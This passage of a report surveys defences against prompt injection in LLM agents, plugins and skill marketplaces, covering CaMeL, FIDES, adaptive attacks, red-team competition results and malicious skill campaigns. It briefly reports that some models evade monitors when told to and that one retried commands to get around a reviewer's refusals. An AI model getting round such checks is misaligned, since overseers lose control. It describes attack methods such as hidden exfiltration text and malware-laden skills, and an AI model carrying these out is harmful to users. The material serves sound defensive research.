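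| Pattern | What it forbids | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Summaries, and requests the developer did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | Tool results cannot change the list of actions | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that need free-form reading across several documents |
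| Dual LLM | The model with tools cannot read untrusted text | Tasks whose instructions are in an email or file |
| Code then execute | Untrusted text cannot change a program written beforehand | Tasks too unpredictable to program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The model cannot see the user's prompt when it writes the reply | Replies that take up details of the user's wording |

Unlike the other designs, context minimisation defends against an attacker who puts the injection in the user's own prompt. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's question into a database query, delete the question, and then write the answer from the query's results. If the customer had slipped in a demand for a huge discount, it would be deleted with the question and would not affect the answer.

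Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little usefulness by planning its actions in advance, because what strangers write should rarely determine which actions it takes. But if the user is replying to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could still make the assistant look up extra private information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

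A coding agent loses much more. In their safest design, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. The coding agent therefore never sees explanations or examples, which are much of what makes documentation useful.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" concludes that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to provide reliable guarantees, and recommends building agents for specific applications. This advice is hard to apply to plugins because a developer needs to know the task and the tools to choose a pattern, but a host such as ChatGPT or Claude lets each user combine plugins and ask for anything.

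### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a much older technique that tracks data through a program and blocks it from going where its label forbids. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft worked out how to apply the technique to agents that choose one step at a time, in a system they call FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

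Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. Combined data takes the stricter label of each kind. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only the people in both sets may read a summary of the two:

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

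One untrusted sentence likewise makes the whole result untrusted.

The host checks these labels before each tool call. Under one policy, the agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone determined the call and its arguments. Under another, the agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The integrity policy, applied directly, stops the attack in the mail example. Once the web page enters the context, the host treats everything the model writes as untrusted and refuses to send mail. But it also refuses when the user has asked to send the summary to a colleague. FIDES avoids some of these refusals by storing untrusted results in variables, as Willison had proposed, so that the planner's context stays trusted. A policy can also require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

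The planner sometimes needs a fact from hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict a quarantined model to answering yes or no, which limits the attacker's influence to one bit.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one strong attack from the suite. The attack succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent, once they had removed cases that AgentDojo misjudged. A simpler defence, in which the model selects the tools it needs at the start and the host disables the rest, let 20 attacks through. With policies enforced, FIDES let none through. The percentage of tasks completed without an attack was as follows:

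| Setting | No protection | Labels and policies only | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered much of the task completion lost with plain labels, except in the travel setting. The policies there permitted most actions anyway, so the variables only made tasks harder for GPT-4o. With OpenAI's o1, a better model, completion in that setting rose from 41% to 68%.

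Even with better models, agents using FIDES cannot complete every task, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is meant to block. In about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, what the agent should do next depends on what it reads.

The guarantee covers only data that moves directly into a tool call. An observer who sees which calls the agent makes may still infer something from the choice. Costa and colleagues chose to leave this gap open because closing it would block almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read something secret.

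The FIDES threat model also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so FIDES protects against a stranger's web page but not against a poisoned description like those in Invariant Labs' attacks. IsolateGPT's threat model does cover plugins that may be hostile. A host that accepts third-party plugins needs protection against both untrusted content and hostile plugins.

Labels also tend to spread until they block too much, a problem called label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents without using a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that either introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it. Labels spread less when agents could contact one another directly, since no intermediary picked up the label on the way. Splitting work among more agents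 also helped, but in the best-connected networks the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal network for each task did not prevent the problem. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a safe way to remove labels. That requires judging when untrusted or secret data has become harmless, which software cannot easily do.

### At most two of three

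Some guidance restricts which abilities an agent may have together, rather than tracking data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) applied the warning he had drawn from the GitHub attack to agents in general.

In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turned a similar idea into a rule. According to Conffab's repost (2025), an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. The third property is broader than its counterpart in Willison's trifecta, a way to send data out, because it includes deleting files and making payments. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

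The page reader and the mail plugin together have all three properties, so the rule would flag the combination even before anyone planted an instruction. It would also flag most useful mail assistants. Meta's example is a bot that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies, all of which users would expect it to do.

Conffab's diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which goes too far. An agent with no private data that reads the web and can post publicly could still spread an attacker's message. The rule itself is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences. It is simple enough for a host to enforce with ordinary code, provided somebody has correctly recorded which properties each plugin has.

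### Sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox limits which files a program can open and which network addresses it can reach. Sandboxing protects users well against local MCP servers. For example, a server that adds numbers could run without access to private keys or the internet. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) reports that coding agents already in use enforce limits through sandboxes, approval modes, and lists of allowed or forbidden commands.

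The operating system has information about files and connections, but not about what the user asked for. Tallam and Miller note that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make the model send private data in a plausible email. A sandbox would not have stopped postmark-mcp either.

With coding agents, one permitted command may start a script that does many other things. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tracks the side effects of an agent's commands, such as a network call made inside a Python script, and applies information-flow rules to them. It blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped fewer than 5% of harmless cases, using one policy for all tasks.

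Other defenses for command-line agents have done worse. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style check that left attack success nearly unchanged. It also tested Progent, another system for limiting an agent's privileges, which cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable measurements. *INFUSE* limits both conclusions to its own command-line adaptations.

### Successors and first products

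Much of the work in 2026 tries to recover lost usefulness. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent inspect untrusted data in a temporary copy of its session. The copy returns only an answer in a restricted form and then disappears, so the original session keeps its trusted label. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. CaMeLoT adds checks that can examine a plan before it runs, and SPA extends information-flow control to agents that keep data between requests.

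On 20 May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Labels for integrity and confidentiality now pass automatically through tool calls. Microsoft's documentation describes FIDES as middleware, a component that a developer adds between the agent and its tools. Microsoft has also described prototypes for GitHub's command-line coding assistant and for MCP. The cases these prototypes should handle include the 2025 GitHub attack.

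Google protects Gemini in its Workspace office products with several layers of defence. These include policies on how the agent may chain actions, according to [un]prompted's *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk. Writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone. No major consumer assistant appears to run CaMeL in full.

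### The designs against the four tests

None of these designs yet meets all four tests for an established pattern when applied to plugins.

| Design | Threat model | Enforceable property | Survival under attack | Default use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | Untrusted text, trusted user | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | Fails if the attacker changes a value such as an address | No |
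| IsolateGPT | Hostile plugins and text | Plugins interact only through the hub | Case studies and benchmark attacks | No |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text, trusted request | Text cannot add steps, and policies check values | Few successes in tests, but branch steering works without policies | No |
| Six patterns | Varies by application | Varies by pattern | Argued from case studies | No |
| FIDES | Untrusted data, trusted tool descriptions | No forbidden direct flow of data | One fixed attack | Optional in Microsoft's toolkit |
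| Rule of Two | Untrusted input | Only if the host enforces it | No published test found | No |
| Operating-system sandbox | Hostile program | Limits on files and network | Long experience with ordinary programs | Common in coding agents |

CaMeL and FIDES come closest to passing the first two tests. On the third, their near-zero attack success rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the hard part is getting the policies right. An adaptive attacker would look for a tool whose policy is too loose, but AgentDojo has only a small, fixed set of tools, and careful researchers wrote the policies for them.

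### Why few developers use them

Adoption has been slow partly because these designs make assistants less useful. With GPT-4o, FIDES cut the completion rate on banking tasks from nearly 99% to about 53%, and few companies would release an assistant after such a large drop. The restrictions also affect the tasks people most want an agent to do, which involve reading something and working out what to do about it.

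However, this cannot explain why most developers of narrow assistants have not used these designs. If Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are right, an email assistant would lose little by planning its actions in advance. Yet Microsoft reports that most agents in production rely on a warning in the system prompt or a homemade list of allowed actions. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, since it offers the alternative. But ready-made tools also became available only recently. Until Microsoft's release in May 2026, a developer using Agent Framework who wanted FIDES had to work from a research prototype.

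Lack of demand is harder to document because nobody appears to have surveyed developers about why they chose not to use these designs, or customers about whether they would accept a less capable assistant in return for a security guarantee. Plugin developers have little reason to label their data or write policies while hosts use neither, and a host that required both would start with very few plugins.

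## 2025 to 2026: training, filters and user approval as defences

Most assistants let the model read untrusted text and then call any plugin the user has connected. Their developers train the model to ignore planted instructions, and try to catch the attacks that still get through by screening what it reads and writes, asking users to approve risky actions, and monitoring what it does.

This approach has advantages over designs such as CaMeL and FIDES. It lets an assistant open a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is meant to block. Nobody has to label data or write a policy for each tool, so the protection extends to plugins that the host's developer has never heard of. When a company trains a more resistant model, all its users benefit at once. A resistant model may also ignore instructions on a web page that would falsify a summary, an attack that CaMeL cannot prevent.

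### What each layer assumes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes an automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red's attacks while trying to preserve their ability to do legitimate work. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models score too well on them for useful comparison.

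The method assumes that resistance to the training attacks will carry over to attacks nobody has written yet. OpenAI's internal tests are limited evidence of this because they also use GPT-Red. Resistance also depends on how an attack arrives. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 0.05% of the time directly through the chat, but 3.77% of the time through tools and outside content, which is how they arrive with plugins.

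A filter is a separate classifier, often a small language model, that labels text as safe or unsafe before the main model reads it or before the host acts on the output. Companies can add one without retraining anything. Filtering relies on malicious text looking different from harmless text, which is doubtful for something like an email claiming that the head of department has approved a refund. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes how an attacker can also disguise an instruction so that the small model fails to interpret it but the larger one follows it. A filter as capable as the main model would remove this weakness but make every request slower and more expensive.

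User approval assumes that the request shows the user what matters and that the user reads it. Its reliability also depends on what triggers the request. With ChatGPT's actions, the host's code determined when to request approval. GPT-6 Astra itself applies a written confirmation policy from OpenAI, which lists when the model must stop for approval, for example before certain purchases or messages. An attacker who misleads the model may therefore also prevent the request.

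Monitoring works only if an attack leaves visible traces and someone, or some program, responds in time. David C recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers usually need several tries to perfect an attack and the early failures may reveal them. OpenAI now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, which takes considerable computing power. It also reports that this model can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and sometimes evades the monitors when testers tell it to. The test covered deliberate evasion, not injection, but the result makes written reasoning a less dependable warning sign.

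### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The most damaging evidence against these layers came in October 2025 from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences. Most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests, which used either a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack method for each defence, ran it with ample computing power and let it adapt after failed attempts. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

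They broke all twelve, most of them with success rates above 90%. Two of the twelve were mainly defences against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its developer's rules. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
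| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On AgentDojo's standard attacks, the success rate against the first two had been as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Those figures accurately measured resistance to the older attacks.

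Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could get through at all, and deliberately did not measure how much effort it took. A rate of 95% therefore does not mean that 95 of every 100 malicious web pages would succeed against a product with one of these defences. The researchers' automated attacks on the filters also had access to each filter's confidence score, which a stranger writing a web page would not normally see in someone else's assistant. However, three of the four filters are public, so an attacker can practise on a private copy.

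The human participants together succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Combining several filters did not solve the problem, because attacks could bypass both the model and every filter tested. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Red Hat compares them to the web application firewalls that companies place in front of websites, which catch known attacks but do not make a badly written site secure.

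All twelve defences rely on a model's judgement at some point, and none resembles CaMeL, so the study does not show that every defence against injection fails.

Later models show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, at least for jailbreaks. In June 2026 the Italian research institute AI4I (2026) made about 50,000 fixed-template attempts on each of several leading models and confirmed success in at most 0.2%. Nearly all the jailbreaks it confirmed came from attacks that another model rewrote after each refusal, and these usually worked within one or two rewrites.

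### A public competition against 13 models

Nasr and colleagues tested defences in isolation. The security company Gray Swan ran a larger test of the models themselves, a three-week competition organised with the UK AI Security Institute, several AI companies and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

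The competition had 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The attacker controls the text of a single marketing email and must make the assistant mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In nearly every scenario, the assistant's reply also had to hide what had happened. Ordinary code checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model usually judged the reply.

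Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools, the closest case to ordinary plugin use, were the most vulnerable overall, with a 4.82% attack success rate compared with 2.51% for coding agents.

These rates understate how often the models took harmful actions, because most attempts counted as successes only if the reply also concealed the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the more resistant models, carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

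In other respects the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which tool call they needed to trigger. Someone planting text on a website would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. They also turned off extended reasoning for most models, so that models that offer it could be compared fairly with those that don't. In a later comparison of two versions of Kimi K2, the one with reasoning resisted attacks somewhat better.

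After the competition, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models from several companies. This overlap suggests that language models share a weakness in how they follow instructions, which goes beyond any one company's training.

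General ability did not explain why some models were more vulnerable than others. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between ability and vulnerability was weak and not statistically significant, so companies apparently have to train models deliberately to resist attacks.

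### Why the number of attempts matters

Even when the success rate is 0.5%, attackers can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
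|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.21% | 3% | 19% | 88% |

The last row uses GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's internal test. An attacker can easily make a thousand attempts by sending the same email to a thousand people who use assistants, or by planting text on a page that many assistants visit.

Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach that rate. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. The formula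 therefore tends to overestimate how quickly repeated attempts raise the success rate, although the rate in the graphical interface test still rose more than fourfold.

The same effect appeared in the competition, where only one attempt in 200 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but participants still beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

Attackers can also test in private, since anyone can open an account, try hundreds of texts against the same model and release only the one that works. Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, and at least half worked again. So once someone has found a working attack, its success rate against victims may be closer to 50% than to 0.5% until the model's developer detects it and trains against it.

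### Resistance in 2026

Gray Swan now runs the competition regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, reports further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan also builds a benchmark from successful attacks, and AI companies now publish their results on it. The figures below are the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. OpenAI published the figures for the GPT models, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for the Claude models.

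| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Both companies more than halved their rates from one model to the next. In September Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most resistant model yet on the external benchmark. Comparisons between the companies are less certain, because Gray Swan updates its collection of attacks. OpenAI's figures are based on 1,810 attacks from the early 2026 rounds, and Anthropic may have used a different set.

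Dziemian and colleagues compared two older Google models by rerunning each successful attack from the competition once. Of these attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. These rates cannot be compared with those in the table, which allow 15 attempts.

Attack success rates are even lower in some settings. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though that result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 2% in similar scenarios. For coding, the digital agency Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

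The improvement is too large and consistent across tests to dismiss. But the Gray Swan benchmark reuses attacks that people wrote against other models, so it doesn't show what the same people could do after a month of working on Claude Opus 5. New competitions are a better measure of that because participants can adapt their attacks to the models being tested. Gray Swan's latest event, a three-week contest with large prizes, targets finished products, so its results should reflect filters and approval steps as well as the model's training.

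### What users approve

In many products, the user's approval is the last check before a message is sent or a payment goes through. Earlier research on phones gave reason to doubt this check. In *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. In their online survey, just 3% could correctly answer three questions about what permissions allowed.

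People using AI agents see far more requests than people installing apps. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Most requests in ordinary work are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users who rarely find a reason to refuse are tempted to stop reading. Invariant Labs had noticed in 2025 that many users of Claude Desktop switched to "Always Allow". Designers most need to know how many people would approve a malicious request, which neither the phone study nor Anthropic's figure measures.

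Even attentive users can evaluate only what they can see. In the WhatsApp attack, the stolen messages were outside the visible part of the approval dialog. A user could in principle check the record of tool calls afterwards, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Their competition therefore required attackers to keep the final reply from revealing the attack, since that reply may be all that a user reads.

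Asking users for confirmation can still reduce harm. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though the tests did not focus specifically on injection. With the confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. A model has to recognise that an action is risky before it can ask about it, and a purchase is easier to recognise as risky than a leak.

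Some products now let a second model make some of these decisions. Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, has another model check certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and block those it considers unsafe. Unlike a person, the reviewing model does not get tired. However, this defence relies on the agent accepting the refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around refusals in 5% of test runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Planted text that reaches the reviewer might also mislead it, since it is a model too.

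### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

David C argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because models do not separate instructions from data. Training, filtering and marking untrusted text can make attacks less likely, but David C advises companies to distrust any product that claims to stop them. In this view, developers should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model has access to. The same argument holds that if an organisation cannot tolerate the possible results, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

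OpenAI conceded the same month that injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) describes the company's comparison of injection to the tricks that swindlers use on employees. Companies cannot train staff never to be deceived, but they still let them answer mail and pay invoices, while limiting what one employee can do alone and watching for unusual payments. On this view, if models become harder to mislead than people, and other checks catch some of the remaining attacks, the risk could fall to a level that users already accept elsewhere.

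This argument depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose an attack misleads the model 1% of the time, a filter misses 10% of attacks, and the user approves 90% of bad requests. If these failures were independent, the attack would succeed roughly once in 1,100 attempts. But an attacker can look for text that defeats both the model and the filter, as Nasr and colleagues did. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 give a rough idea of how much extra safeguards can help against persistent attacks. On the graphical interface, the safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Opus 4.6 is an older model that did badly in this setting, and newer models start from much lower rates.

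The comparison with employees also has a weak point. A swindler has to approach each employee separately, and a trick that works on one may fail on the next. Millions of people use copies of the same model, so an attack that works on one copy will often work on the others until the developer responds. But the developer can retrain or update every copy at once, which no employer can do with its staff.

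The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on how much harm one attack can do. If the harm is a falsified restaurant summary, a rate of 2% over 15 attempts may be good enough to prevent most of it. The same rate would be alarming for an assistant that can transfer a company's money, where one successful attack could outweigh years of saved work. For such cases David C favours a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that has read someone's text has only that person's privileges. An assistant that had just read a stranger's web page could then no longer read or send the user's mail, even to pass on a summary the user had asked it to send.

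## October 2025 to late 2026: skill marketplaces and the attempt to vet them

A user who installs an agent skill wants the model to follow a stranger's instructions, which developers train models to ignore. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen products now support it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). People share skills through public marketplaces, which rely mainly on automated scanners to find the malicious ones.

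### How an agent loads a skill

The only file a skill must contain is SKILL.md. It starts with a short header that gives the skill's name and description, and the rest is instructions in ordinary prose. Li and colleagues give the example of a skill for PDF files. Its description says to use it when the user mentions PDFs. Its instructions tell the agent to run a script from the same folder, and to download the PDF first if it is on the web.

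The agent loads a skill in three stages:

1. At startup, the host puts the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt.
2. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads the rest of that skill's SKILL.md into its context.
3. If the instructions call for it, the agent opens further files from the folder or runs its scripts.

This lets a user install hundreds of skills without filling the context, but a dishonest author can exploit each stage. The description reaches the model in every session, even if the agent never uses the skill. When the agent runs a script, only the output enters the context, so the model may never see the code. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a skill called math-calculator whose script gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer.

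### Why a skill is harder to check than a typed tool

ChatGPT could send Kayak's plugin only the requests listed in its API specification. A skill has no such list of permitted functions and inputs. Its instructions can direct the agent to use any file, command or network connection the agent can access.

A skill's author can list the tools it may use in an optional header field, but the standard does not require hosts to enforce this list. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field when authorising tool use, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. A limit that worked during a reviewer's test may therefore have no effect in another product.

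The user usually approves a skill once, after reading the description and perhaps glancing at the file. That approval covers everything the skill later tells the agent to do, in every session. It also carries over to new versions, so an author can rewrite the instructions without needing new approval. In December 2025 the research group Cato CTRL demonstrated the danger with a skill that was supposed to make GIF images but also downloaded and ran ransomware. Deleting a bad skill may not undo the damage, because it may have added instructions to files such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at startup.

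Li and colleagues see skills as a step back from ChatGPT plugins, which ran on their developers' servers and had to pass a review. OpenAI's store review was thin, however, so the comparison makes the plugins look safer than they were. How much harm a skill can do also depends on the host. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on isolation.

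Designs such as CaMeL and FIDES offer little protection against a malicious skill. They keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work, but that model has to read a skill to use it. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) and *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) both make this point. The designs could still protect an agent when a legitimate skill tells it to fetch a malicious web page.

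### Who can publish a skill

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared three skill marketplaces in March 2026. One of them, ClawHub, serves OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, while the other two list skills for many agents.

| Marketplace | Skills listed | How a skill gets in | Where the files are |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 18,412 | The author uploads it after logging in with GitHub | On ClawHub |
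| skills.sh | 86,800 | Someone installs it with the site's command-line tool; no login | In the author's GitHub repository |
| SkillsDirectory | 36,109 | The author submits it with a GitHub login, and the site moderates it | Mostly in the author's GitHub repository |

Even the size of a marketplace is uncertain. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counted 48,682 skills by 17,130 authors in a public copy of the full ClawHub registry from the same month, without merging near-identical skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) later collected 85,130. Another site, SkillsMP, indexes more than four million skill files and runs no scanner.

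If a marketplace lists files that remain on GitHub and their author renames the account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put different files at the listed address. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories vulnerable to this, affecting 121 skills, one of which had been downloaded 2,032 times. The researchers registered the old account names to keep attackers from taking them.

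### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, attackers filled ClawHub with fake productivity skills that stole passwords and keys, a campaign known as ClawHavoc. *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious packages, and *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing Cisco, reports more than 800. Both put the share at roughly 20% of the skills listed. That implies registries of about 5,900 and 4,000 skills, so the counts probably come from different dates.

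ClawHub accepted skills from any account more than a week old, so uploading was easy. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious ClawHub skills, 607 of which required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from this collection, only 193 skills remained, and they confirmed 148 as malicious. The large totals therefore reflect repeated uploads more than a wide variety of attacks.

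After reports of such attacks, marketplaces began scanning skills and showing users the results. ClawHub used VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and its own language-model check. By June 2026 it also displayed results from NVIDIA's SkillSpector and five more language-model checks, according to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026). skills.sh uses scanners from the security companies Gen, Snyk and Socket.

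Scanning did not keep all malicious skills out of the marketplaces. *MalSkills* (2026) examined 150,108 skills from seven registries and confirmed 400 as malicious, 262 of them in three registries that said they already ran security checks.

A larger campaign followed in July. Li and colleagues, citing the security company Zenity Labs, report that its skills were installed more than 1.7 million times and collected login keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines. The number of victims may be much lower, since automated systems can install the same skill repeatedly and attackers are known to inflate download counts. The platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of being told, but copies survived in other repositories, on sites that mirrored the listings and on users' computers.

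### Vulnerable, flagged and malicious

Estimates of the share of dangerous skills range from about 0.1% to nearly half, mainly because researchers have counted different things. A vulnerable skill contains a weakness that someone could exploit, a flagged skill has set off a scanner, and a malicious skill was written to harm the user.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, produced the most cited figure for vulnerable skills. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and SkillsMP, and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and dead links. They used two automated tools to select 12,847 candidates and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assess each one. They classified 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of the 31,132, as having at least one vulnerability.

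The study uses "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, because its method could not reliably distinguish them. In a sample the researchers sorted by category, the most common problem was not pinning a software dependency to a specific version. They tested the method on 200 skills that two people had labelled by hand. It found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills, and 86.7% of its warnings were correct. The 26.1% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many skills contain something worth checking, but not of how many are malicious. The study also reports that 5.2% had patterns strongly suggesting malicious intent, but one of those patterns is downloading and running an outside script, which many legitimate installers do.

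*Do Not Mention This to the User* looked instead for malicious behaviour in 98,380 skills, collected from the same two marketplaces in January 2026. A search for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its file and network activity. Two researchers then examined the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. One attacker was behind more than half of the 157. The registries removed them all after the researchers reported them.

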